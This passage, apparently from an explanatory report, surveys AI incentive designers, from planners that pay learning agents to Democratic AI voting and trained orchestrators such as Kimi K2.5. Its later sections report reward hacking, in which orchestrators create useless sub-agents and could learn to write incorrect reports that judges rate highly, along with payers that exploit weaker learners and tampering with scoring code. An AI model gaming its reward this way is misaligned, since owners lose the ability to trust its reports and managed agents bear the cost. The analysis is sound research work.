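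Early in the Prisoner's Dilemma runs, the planner rewarded cooperation. Once the players cooperated most of the time, it stopped rewarding them and relied on the threat of a penalty for defecting, which added less to its cost term. That term counts rewards and penalties alike. Suppose a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating and a penalty of 1.5 for defecting influence behaviour equally. When players cooperate a quarter of the time, the bonus adds an average of 0.375 per player per round to the cost term, and the penalty adds 1.125. When they cooperate 99% of the time, the bonus adds almost 1.5 and the penalty only 0.015.

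The players would presumably rather keep the bonus, but the planner's total doesn't count it. They still get about 3 each, compared with 1 without a planner. But a planner with a less friendly goal could use the same threat, and an owner who looked only at its spending would see almost no sign of it.

### What happens when the payments stop

After the planner was switched off, cooperation survived only in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium (neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone). In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, each player gains by defecting as soon as the penalty disappears. An owner can therefore switch the planner off in some games, but in others has to keep it running even if it hardly ever intervenes.

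*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for a much wider class of learners. In the long run, a no-regret learner does at least as well on average as if it had always chosen the single best action. A designer can steer such learners to a target equilibrium with payments whose average per round shrinks to zero, but no fixed total budget is enough for games of every length. The players in Stag Hunt kept cooperating without payment, but the proof has to cover every no-regret learner, including any that would drift away from the target.

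If the target isn't an equilibrium, the designer has to keep paying, as *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) explains for games with very large populations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation isn't an equilibrium, but Baumann's planner still spent less and less because it was allowed to impose penalties, which cost nothing as long as nobody defects. Zhang and colleagues allow only payments of zero or more.

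### Redistribution and imperfect information

In the revenue-neutral variant, the planner could move money between the players but not add or remove any. Cooperation hardly changed in Chicken, fell somewhat in the Prisoner's Dilemma and became unreliable in Stag Hunt. The spread of the Stag Hunt results is consistent with seven of the ten runs ending in near-complete cooperation and three in none.

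Baumann suggests that the best intervention in Stag Hunt is to make mutual defection worse and mutual cooperation better, which redistribution cannot do for both players at once. Yet redistribution could in principle solve all three games, because cooperating would always be the better choice if a lone defector had to give the cooperator slightly more than 1. The failures therefore seem to come from the learning. Under the cap of 3, an unrestricted planner can reward cooperation with 3 and penalise defection by 3, a difference of 6. A planner that redistributes evenhandedly can act only when the players choose differently, which halves the difference to 3.

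The planner also did worse when it had less information. In the main experiments, it knew the players' parameters and their exact expected payoffs. When it had to estimate those payoffs from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken, though it stayed at 96% in Stag Hunt. The planner also paid out four to eleven times as much.

Baumann then tried a more complicated game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. Over 250,000 episodes, the total payoff rose in all five runs, though only slightly in some, and never reached the level of full cooperation. If both agents grabbed every coin, each could expect a payoff of zero, but in one run an agent ended up well below that. Maximising the total does not prevent this if the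 other agent gains more. Baumann calls the results mixed and the training brittle.

### Agents that pay each other

The rule grew out of an earlier technique, learning with opponent-learning awareness, in which an agent shapes another's learning for its own advantage. Baumann and colleagues kept the anticipation of a learning step but replaced the selfish goal with the total payoff. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) returned to a self-interested goal but kept the rewards to other agents. Its agent, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), plays the game and also learns how much to reward others for their actions.

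LIO has two sets of parameters, θ for its own play and φ for its payments. After an episode, every agent j that receives payments takes a learning step:

θ′ⱼ = θⱼ + β · ∂(game reward of j + payments to j)/∂θⱼ,

where β is the step size. The agents then play a new episode with their updated behaviour, and each payer i changes φᵢ in the direction

Σⱼ (∂θ′ⱼ/∂φᵢ) · (∂Jᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ) − α · ∂Lᵢ/∂φᵢ.

Jᵢ is the payer's own reward from the game, Lᵢ is the amount it paid out, and α is the weight on that cost. As in the planner's rule, each term of the sum multiplies the effect of a payment on someone's learning by the value of the resulting behaviour. The planner's rule measures that value by everyone's payoff, W, while LIO uses the payer's own payoff, Jᵢ. LIO also measures the effect only after the others have taken their step. When Yang and colleagues used a single episode for both the step and the measurement,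 the agent did worse and paid more than it needed to.

They tested LIO in three kinds of game:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Two LIO agents learned to cooperate, ending near the best possible total. Yang and colleagues also proved this for an idealised version. The payer gains 2 whenever its partner cooperates, so it keeps raising the reward for cooperating relative to the one for defecting until the difference exceeds the partner's cost of 1.
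- **Escape Room.** An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and moving to the lever costs 1. LIO agents came close to the best possible totals, 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Ordinary learners ended up with negative totals.
- **Cleanup.** Apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. One of two LIO agents learned to clean while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. They collected almost as many apples as agents trained directly on the total.

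Yang and colleagues also gave ordinary learners a "give reward" action. This helped in some runs of Escape Room and failed in others, as we would expect if the benefit of giving a reward only appears many episodes later. A version of LIO that had to infer the other agents' parameters from their actions still solved the game, but more slowly.

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues also checked which actions one LIO agent rewarded. At first it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the waste. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses too, probably because its usual partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference. A new partner could have earned rewards for shots that cleaned nothing.

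### When selfish payments help everyone

Agents trained only on their own rewards did so well together because a payer has to make cooperation worthwhile for the recipient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0 to 4, the planner values an act of cooperation at 2, since the partner gains 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A selfish payer values its partner's cooperation at 3 because it ignores the partner's loss. But if it has to cover that loss by paying the partner slightly more than 1 to cooperate, its net gain is also about 2.

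This works only if the payer bears the expense. Yang and colleagues set the cost weight α to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so payments were free to the payer. That did no harm, because the gains from cooperation exceeded the losses. But with free payments, an agent would also pay someone to lose 5 so that it could gain 1. Payments are also free to an AI supervisor that spends its owner's money, like the one that set the miner's bonus in the gold mine example.

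The gains can also be very unequal. When Yang and colleagues paired LIO with an ordinary learner that could not make payments, LIO paid its partner to cooperate but had no incentive to cooperate itself, so it defected. Their total reward was higher than under mutual defection but lower than under mutual cooperation. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) describes the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players get 1/3 without payments. One player offers the other just over 1/3 to cooperate, defects, and ends up with almost 5/3, while the other still gets about 1/3.

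Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games with no-regret learners, payments leave both players at least as well off once neither wants to change its payment policy. This result depends on the recipient's ability to learn. In a lopsided version of Escape Room, only one agent could use the door, and its helper could earn only payments. LIO brought the total reward close to the maximum of 9, yet the helper, an ordinary learner, averaged less than the zero it could have had by staying put. Yang and colleagues explain that once the helper got used to pulling the lever, it rarely tried anything else, so LIO no longer had to compensate it fully for doing so. A no-regret learner would eventually have stopped helping. A payer that understands a weaker learner could exploit it on purpose, for instance by changing a contract midway.

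The payer doesn't have to compensate third parties. Suppose the payer would gain 3 from an action, while the recipient would lose 1 and a bystander would lose 4. The payer will buy the action even though it lowers the total by 2, but a planner that maximised the total would not. In the auctions that Kolumbus and colleagues study, the seller is the bystander. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the top two bidders value an item at 10 and 8. The seller should get 8, but if the top bidder's software pays its rivals a tiny sum to bid zero, the seller gets nothing. The total stays the same because the item still goes to the person who values it most, so a planner that maximised the total would have no reason to object.

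Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, show that the effect of steering on the other agent depends heavily on the steering agent's goal. They trained a small language model to influence how a second model learned, only through how it played and without payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners got 1 each, while the steering model got 3.96 and its partner got 0.10. The steering model cooperated often enough at first to keep its partner cooperating, and then gradually less. When the researchers changed only the steering model's payoffs, so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the same training method led both models to cooperate, and the partner got 2.86.

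A more benevolent goal for the steering model does not always work better. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding it with the sum of both payoffs. In the resulting equilibrium, it cooperated while its partner defected. Without payments, it can punish a defector only by defecting itself, which would lower the sum further. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) instead gives each agent an extra internal reward for influencing others in return for how they have affected it. This encourages cooperation without the agent having to calculate others' learning steps.

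### Steering learners that the designer does not understand

A designer outside the laboratory usually won't know its agents' learning rules. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the designer guesses wrong. They steered pairs of agents in Stag Hunt towards cooperation, with learning speeds that averaged either 0.7 (slow) or 1.0 (fast). Payments designed for fast learners brought slow learners to the target in only 13% of runs. Payments designed for slow learners worked on fast ones but cost 8.2, compared with 5.6 for payments designed for fast learners. A third method, which updated its estimate of the learning speed as it observed the agents, succeeded in 87% of runs with slow learners and 99% with fast ones. In each case, its payments cost close to the lowest amount that worked reliably.

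Agents may also have a reason to make themselves hard to predict. Huang and colleagues simulated "avaricious" agents that learn more slowly when payments are high, which can earn them more before they reach the target. These agents look like ordinary ones when payments are small, so the designer has to test them with larger payments early on. With ten agents of unknown types, a designer trained to run informative tests identified them almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random testing took more than 300. This result required the designer to have a list of possible types that included the true ones. An agent that slowed down for a reason missing from the list could still mislead the designer.

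Other designers learn from repeated trials with the same agents. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), a planner sets payments for a season, observes the agents' behaviour imperfectly, and revises the payments for the next season to reduce a social cost.

A language model can also design the incentives. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design for Cooperative Multi-Agent* (2026), a model wrote reward functions for pairs of learning agents and did best when it had explicit measurements of the incentives those functions created. In a cooking game that needed two chefs, scores fell from above 65 to 0.4 when credit for an intermediate step went only to the chef who performed it instead of being shared.

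A designer can also use payments to learn what agents want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a designer, or principal, that starts out knowing nothing about the agents' preferences. Suppose an agent secretly values action A by 0.3 more than action B. Raising the payment for B until the agent switches is an unreliable test, because a learner also responds to earlier payments. Instead, the principal keeps adjusting its payments to make the agent's total reward as small as possible, while the agent tries to make it as large as possible. On average, the payments settle at 0.3 more for B than for A, which cancels out the agent's preference and so reveals it to the principal.

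The principal can then steer the agents towards whatever gives it the most utility after payments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that, over a long enough game, a principal that starts without knowing the agents' preferences can do about as well as it could have guaranteed by knowing them from the start.

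## Who decides what the designer should maximise?

Most of the designers described so far pursued objectives that researchers had chosen for them, such as the total payoff or equality times productivity. Somebody would have to make that choice even if the designer never made a mistake, and sensible objectives can rank the same outcomes differently.

Suppose a designer can give two workers incomes of either 10 and 90 or 30 and 50. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini index, which for two people is the gap between their incomes divided by twice their total. The index has a maximum of (N − 1)/N for N people, so the AI Economist multiplies the index by N/(N − 1), which is 2 here, to make it run from 0 to 1. It then defines equality as 1 minus the result.

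| | Incomes 10 and 90 | Incomes 30 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 80 |
| Gini index | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| Equality | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Equality times total income | 20 | 60 |

A designer that maximises total income picks incomes of 10 and 90 for the two workers, while one that maximises equality times total income picks 30 and 50. Neither has made an error, and more data about the workers wouldn't show which objective is right.

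For two people, the combined score always equals twice the lower income, although it looks like a compromise between rich and poor. Incomes of 30 and 50 score 60, and so do incomes of 30 and 5,000. With four people, the score is a weighted sum of their incomes, with weights of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 from the poorest to the richest, so an extra coin for the richest person never raises it. The scaling of the Gini index can also change which incomes score higher. Without scaling, incomes of 10 and 120 would score 75, and incomes of 30 and 50 would score 70. With scaling, they score 20 and 60.

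In Zheng and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the AI Economist raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes, so an owner who cared only about output would have done better without it.

### Letting the players vote

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a welfare formula. They trained an AI to share out money in a game so that as many players as possible would vote for its rule. In their view, this means AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, don't have to choose the objective.

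Four people play the game for ten rounds. In every round, one "head" player receives 10 coins and three "tail" players all receive the same amount, which is 10 or fewer. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divides it among the players.

Koster and colleagues began with three rules from political philosophy. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, a libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for every coin a player put in, and a liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contributed. Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows:

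| Rule | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

When Koster and colleagues tried these rules on 756 people, each had a weakness. Under equal division, a contributed coin returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players soon gave more, but the head player did not. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the head player gets back 8.8 coins if everyone contributes everything, but keeps 10 by contributing nothing.

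To win votes, a rule therefore has to please the three tail players without driving away the head player, who has the most money to contribute.

### Simulated voters

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate about 4,000 people from pilot experiments, because training an AI directly on human players would have taken too long and cost too much. The AI practised on these simulated players for 10,000 updates. At each update, the simulated players played 512 pairs of games, with one game in each pair under the AI's rule and the other under the liberal egalitarian rule, and cast 2,048 votes. The AI's training reward was the expected number of votes in its favour.

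The pilot data suggested that people vote mainly according to their payout relative to their endowment. If r is a player's payout divided by their endowment, summed over the ten rounds, the simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose a player is undecided, and rule A then pays them one more coin over the whole game. If they receive 2 coins a round, r rises by 0.5 and the chance that they vote for A rises from 50% to 67%. For a head player, who receives 10 coins a round, r rises by only 0.1 and the chance rises to 53%. The training reward therefore weighted payouts to poorer players more heavily, as an explicit welfare formula might. Koster and colleagues took this weighting from people's behaviour, but they still had to choose whose behaviour to record and how to model it.

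### The AI's rule and its rivals

The AI learned a version of the liberal egalitarian rule. It paid players roughly in proportion to the share of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, without being told how either worked. They then voted for the one they wanted to play again. Each rule's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

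| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They gave tail players too little credit for contributing generously from small endowments. The researchers delayed the AI's decisions to roughly match human reaction times, so that players would not favour it for its speed.

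The rival AI had trained on simulated players that cared only about their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it paid mostly the tail players, who hold three of the four votes. The head player soon stopped contributing, and the tail players earned less too. The other AI had trained on simulated players that imitated real people, so it learned more accurately how much it could favour the tail players before the head player stopped contributing.

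The AI's rule narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule overall, but its share of the vote varied widely with the players' endowments. In a preprint of *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the AI's rule won 64.5% of votes when all players had 10 coins but only 43.5% when the tail players had 2. The prediction, based on simulated voters, was between 51% and 52% in every condition. The published version combines the two most unequal conditions, where the AI's rule won 47.4%, and describes the two rules as equally good there. The statistical test was one-tailed, so it could detect a win for the AI's rule but not a loss.

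### An election between identical rules

Democratic AI needed a strong rival to train against, which the researchers had to find first. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement by having the AI compete with copies of itself. The AI starts with a random rule. A group of people plays two games and votes for one of them, without knowing that both use the same rule. Only the players' behaviour differs between the games, but over many groups the votes show which experiences people like. The researchers train simulated players on this data, use them to improve the rule, and repeat the process with new people.

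After seven rounds with 1,656 people, which cost about $40,000, the AI had learned a rule similar to the one from Democratic AI, using about a quarter as much data. The rule became harsher along the way. When the tail players had 8 coins and contributed 2, a head player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund under its fourth version and 6.1% under its seventh.

HCMD-zero also made fewer assumptions about voters, because it predicted votes from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts instead of from one measure fixed in advance. The final rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by members of the same group, describes the rule as more popular than "strong baseline" policies, which somewhat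 overstates a borderline result against one other rule.

Balaguer and colleagues warn that their method is viable only where it is safe to try unfinished rules on people. An unfinished tax could make someone lose their home, whereas a player in a game may lose only a small bonus.

### Majorities and minorities

Suppose three people vote on whether to receive 40, 40 and 0 coins or 30 coins each. If each person votes for the division that gives them more, the unequal one wins by two votes to one. It has a lower total income, 80 against 90, and a lower score on equality multiplied by total income, 40 against 90. Someone who cared most about the worst-off person would also reject it. An AI that maximises votes would choose it, and better training would only make the AI more reliable at finding such majorities.

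Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. The failure of the AI trained on selfish players suggests that the danger was also smaller because the head player could punish the majority by withholding coins, so the majority didn't gain from exploiting that player. The person who gets 0 in the three-person example has no such power, and neither do many real minorities.

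The AI also had to treat all four player positions alike, so it couldn't, for example, learn to pay player 2 nothing. But its inputs included each player's endowment, which it could have used to disadvantage a minority.

In the preprint, Koster and colleagues say it would be possible, for wider use, to add protections for minorities to the training reward, much as the law protects minorities from elected majorities, but they stop short of recommending it. A strong enough protection would rule out 40, 40 and 0. Somebody would have to decide how strong to make it and whom it covers, which brings back much of the choice that voting was supposed to remove.

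Majority preferences can also go in circles. Suppose A, B and C are dividing 90 coins:

- A and B get 45 each and C gets nothing.
- A gets 60, B gets nothing and C gets 30. A and C prefer this to the division above.
- A gets nothing, B gets 30 and C gets 60. B and C prefer this to the division above.

But A and B prefer the first division to the last, so every division loses to another and the order of the votes can decide the result. Koster and colleagues simulated a tournament among the rules from which they chose the rivals, and found no such cycles. That is reassuring for this game, but a designer with more freedom to single out individuals could still encounter cycles.

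### Voting for rules that people don't understand

People who vote after ten rounds are judging their experience of a rule, which can be misleading. A player whose partners happened to be generous, for example, may credit the referee. HCMD-zero relies on these differences in experience, since its voters choose between two referees that follow exactly the same rule.

Players also answered questions about the referees in the Democratic AI experiments. The best predictor of their vote was which referee they thought would make them personally better off, although their views about fairness and cooperation also mattered. They rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, even though the egalitarian rule just divides the fund equally. Koster and colleagues call this "perhaps incongruous", and it suggests that people can find a rule clear without knowing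 what it is.

The researchers gave their AI no memory of earlier rounds so that its rule would be easier to explain. Its decisions therefore depend only on current endowments and contributions, and a two-dimensional chart can show how it divides the fund. The researchers concede that people might have voted differently if they had read an explanation or known which referee was human.

The same group later dropped the voting and the restriction on memory. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), an AI divides a pool of up to 200 units among four people, who each decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%. The researchers trained the AI to maximise the total amount that people kept over the game, with every unit counting equally. When the pool was shared equally, it usually collapsed,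 and shares proportional to past returns tended to drive players out. The AI learned to cut off people who returned nothing for a few rounds and then tempt them back with a generous offer. People kept about 150% more in total than under the best of the simple rules the researchers first tried.

The AI's policy was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule gives more to people who returned more until the pool is almost full, and then divides it more equally. A retrained version of the AI produced a higher total than the simple rule, but less equality. Players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. A designer rewarded for popularity instead of the total would probably choose the simple rule over the AI's policy.

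We can't tell whether people preferred the simple rule because it led to greater equality, because it was explained to them, or both. The researchers described how the rule worked, but deliberately told people only the AI's goal, which was for everyone to make as much money as possible. A fairer test would need equally informative descriptions of both, but it is hard to describe a neural network whose decisions depend on the whole history of the game.

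In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) also evaluated an AI without using votes, by measuring how often group members cooperated. Their planner recommended which members should be connected, and by the end 77.7% of choices were cooperative, compared with 42.8% in groups with fixed connections. High cooperation may be a good objective for such a group, but the researchers again chose it for the members.

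### More than a vote

Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers behind Democratic AI, said in a University of Exeter announcement (2022) that learning from votes ensures that humans remain "in the loop". Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object that voting alone doesn't make a system democratic. They draw on several theories of democracy. Joseph Schumpeter emphasised competition between leaders for the right to govern, while Robert Dahl emphasised the organisations through which groups make themselves heard. Jürgen Habermas held that citizens should settle questions by argument, and may change their minds as they do. An algorithm that adds up existing preferences leaves no room for such deliberation.

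Sætra and colleagues also worry that the label could make the public more willing to accept rule by experts, and that power would pass to the corporations with the data and computers. In the investment game, players could vote for a referee but could not propose a rule, form a party or persuade one another.

In response to the general worry about "AI government", Koster and colleagues say that Democratic AI is a method for discovering policies, and that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt them. The preprint adds that researchers keep some control because they choose the rival rules and examine the result. This limits the AI's power, but it gives the researchers considerable power over what people can vote for. An owner who wanted a particular rule to win could pit it against weak rivals.

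In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues accept that training on votes offers only "a limited version of democracy". They suggest choosing participants more carefully, using better voting rules, and having language models help people deliberate before they vote. They also warn that people who know an AI will learn from their behaviour may try to influence the final rule. The lottery in the investment game makes an honest vote the best choice for the next few rounds, but not necessarily for someone who hopes to shape a lasting policy.

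### One designer, two objectives

A language model can now do much of the design work, which makes it easier to see how much the objective matters. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, May 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as a researcher to improve the instructions for a second language model, which wrote a program to control all the players in a game. Claude could rewrite the second model's prompts, change the feedback it received and give it helper functions. Claude then tested the resulting program and kept any changes that raised the score.

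One of the games was a ten-player version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from the previous section. A player loses 1 point for cleaning and gains 1 for an apple. In half of the Cleanup runs, the score was the players' total reward, and in the other half it was the reward of the worst-off player. The researcher model's instructions were otherwise the same and never linked either objective to a particular strategy. The table shows averages over two runs.

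| Model writing the program | Objective | Total reward per step | Equality | Worst-off player's reward over the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the researcher model maximised the players' total reward, it encouraged programs in which some players always cleaned while others collected apples, and none of the four runs included an explicit way of sharing the cleaning. All four runs included one when the model maximised the reward of the worst-off player. In three of these, players took turns on a timetable, and in the fourth they all switched between cleaning and collecting together.

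With Gemini, sharing the work lowered the total by only about 1% and left the worst-off player about 500 points better off. An owner who checked only the total would hardly notice the difference between the two designs. With Sonnet, which struggled to write the more complicated programs, the total fell by about 18%.

This conflict doesn't always arise. In Gathering, where four players collect apples and nobody has to clean, maximising the total also produced nearly equal rewards. When Gallego used a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, to write the programs for Cleanup, maximising the outcome for the worst-off player produced a higher total (1.71) than maximising the total directly (0.87). The fairness objective apparently led the researcher model towards a kind of coordination that the smaller model could manage. Gallego ran each objective only once, so the result may not hold in general.

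The players in these games couldn't object to their roles, because one program controlled all of them. A person or self-interested agent who lost 200 points as a permanent cleaner would have good reason to quit. Gallego describes the arrangement as a division of labour in which a human decides what to optimise and the AI decides how. He put the evaluation code out of the AI's reach so that it couldn't raise its score by changing how the score worked.

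## How do AI managers game their own rewards?

A designer that can't tamper with its scoring code can still raise its score by steering agents towards what the formula counts and away from what it leaves out. In a company or a team of AI agents, where the designer is usually called a manager, the damage then shows up in the work of those it manages.

### How a bad measure reaches the worker

Suppose a call centre worker divides her effort between closing calls (x) and making sure callers' problems stay solved (y). The centre's owner can measure x but not y. Her first unit of total effort doesn't reduce her payoff, but effort beyond that reduces it by (x + y − 1)²/2. The value to the owner is √x + √y, so both tasks matter and each has diminishing returns.

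Without a bonus, she works one unit. She has no reason to prefer either task, so we assume she splits her effort evenly. Then x = y = 0.5, and the owner's value is 1.41.

Now the owner puts an AI manager in charge and scores it on x. The manager pays the worker 0.5 for each unit of x. She adds effort until any more would cost her as much as it earns, which happens when x + y − 1 = 0.5. Effort on y earns nothing, so she supplies x = 1.5 and y = 0. The manager's score triples from 0.5 to 1.5. The owner's value drops to √1.5, or about 1.22, before subtracting 0.75 in wages.

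The worker is now putting in 50% more effort and doing exactly what her bonus rewards. As with the gold miner, monitoring her more closely would not reveal the fault in the manager's score. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for human employers in 1991 and found that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when an important task is hard to measure.

The owner might charge the manager for the wages, which would have stopped the supervisor in the gold mine example from overpaying the miner. A bonus of b per unit leads to x = 1 + b and wages of b(1 + b), so the manager's score after wages is (1 + b)(1 − b) = 1 − b². The manager therefore does best with the smallest bonus that still gets the worker to choose x over y. Wages fall almost to zero, but the worker still neglects y. The owner's value is about 1.00, which is more than the 0.47 left after wages under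 the larger bonus but well below the 1.41 with no bonus.

### The reward behind Kimi's agent swarm

AI developers face a similar measurement problem when they train a model to manage other models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey by Chenchen Zhang, describes Kimi K2.5 as the clearest public example of a trained manager. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell systems in which agents work in parallel, but they don't disclose in their public documents whether they train the coordination itself.

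*Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training an orchestrator that can divide a large task, such as a search across many websites, among sub-agents it creates, then combine their results. Only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, which avoids the two-level learning that made the AI Economist unstable. Moonshot also keeps them fixed because the final result is a poor guide to which of them to reward. A sub-agent can do well even when the final answer is wrong, or badly even when it is correct.

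The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, scores the solution to the whole task. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Moonshot added it because an orchestrator in training tends to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse, and then never learns whether delegation would have worked better. However, r_parallel can also lead the orchestrator to create many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and classes it as reward hacking. The middle term, r_finish, is meant to prevent this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete.

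Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, each sub-agent adds 0.02, and the finishing term adds 0.5 if the sub-agents complete all their subtasks. An orchestrator that divides the work sensibly among five sub-agents gets 80% of answers right, while one that creates 30 useless sub-agents and does the work itself gets 60% right.

| Behaviour | Answer only | Answer and creation | All three terms |
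|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sub-agents with useful subtasks | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 sub-agents that finish nothing | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 sub-agents with trivial subtasks | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With the creation term alone, an orchestrator gets more reward for creating useless sub-agents than useful ones. Adding the finishing term gives a sensible orchestrator more reward than one whose sub-agents finish nothing, but an orchestrator that assigns trivial subtasks gets even more. The finishing term therefore works only as well as the check on whether a subtask was worth doing.

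Moonshot's other safeguard is to reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, which leaves only the first column of the table. Zheng and colleagues similarly rewarded their tax planner for being unpredictable early on, then withdrew the bonus. These bonuses encourage a learner to explore, but would distort its behaviour if they stayed.

Once the two extra terms are gone, the reward depends only on r_perf. Moonshot uses fixed rules to score tasks with checkable answers. For open-ended tasks, it uses other AI models as judges, with several different scoring guides, partly to make the judges harder to game. An orchestrator could therefore stop creating useless sub-agents and still learn to produce incorrect reports that a judge rates highly.

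### Counting only the slowest sub-agent

Moonshot also limits how long the orchestrator may take, using a measure it calls critical steps. At each stage, the measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent).

If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 11 critical steps, although the orchestrator and sub-agents took 21 steps in total. Dividing the same work into 7, 7 and 6 steps lowers the count to 8. The orchestrator therefore gains by dividing work evenly, but gains little from adding sub-agents that don't shorten the longest job.

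It doesn't lose much by adding them either. A fourth sub-agent that spends three steps on something useless leaves the count at 11, even though the extra computing costs money. Moonshot separately describes a reward for using less text, which may discourage some of this waste.

The trained orchestrator is useful. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm answered 78.4% of questions correctly, compared with 60.6% for a single Kimi agent. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent, and reached a given score three to four and a half times faster. In Moonshot's training curves, accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel rose together. Successful delegation should produce this pattern, but the creation bonus also pushes the number of agents up, so that increase alone would be little evidence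 that delegation was working.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, separately measures how many sub-agents run at once on average and how much time the system saves compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This could be a habit left over from the creation bonus, or Kimi may have divided its tasks less evenly. Comparing finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

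*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists four decisions a manager has to make besides whether to create sub-agents: whom to give a task to, what to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Zhang found no explicit method for training the decision to stop in the 84 works the paper collected. A manager might therefore learn when to create sub-agents but not when to end the work. Zhang also notes that sharing one reward across a team dilutes the credit for any single contribution, and that the result may not reveal whether creating a particular sub-agent was a good decision. These problems probably get worse as teams grow. Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents for Kimi K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6.

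### Managers that favour cheating workers

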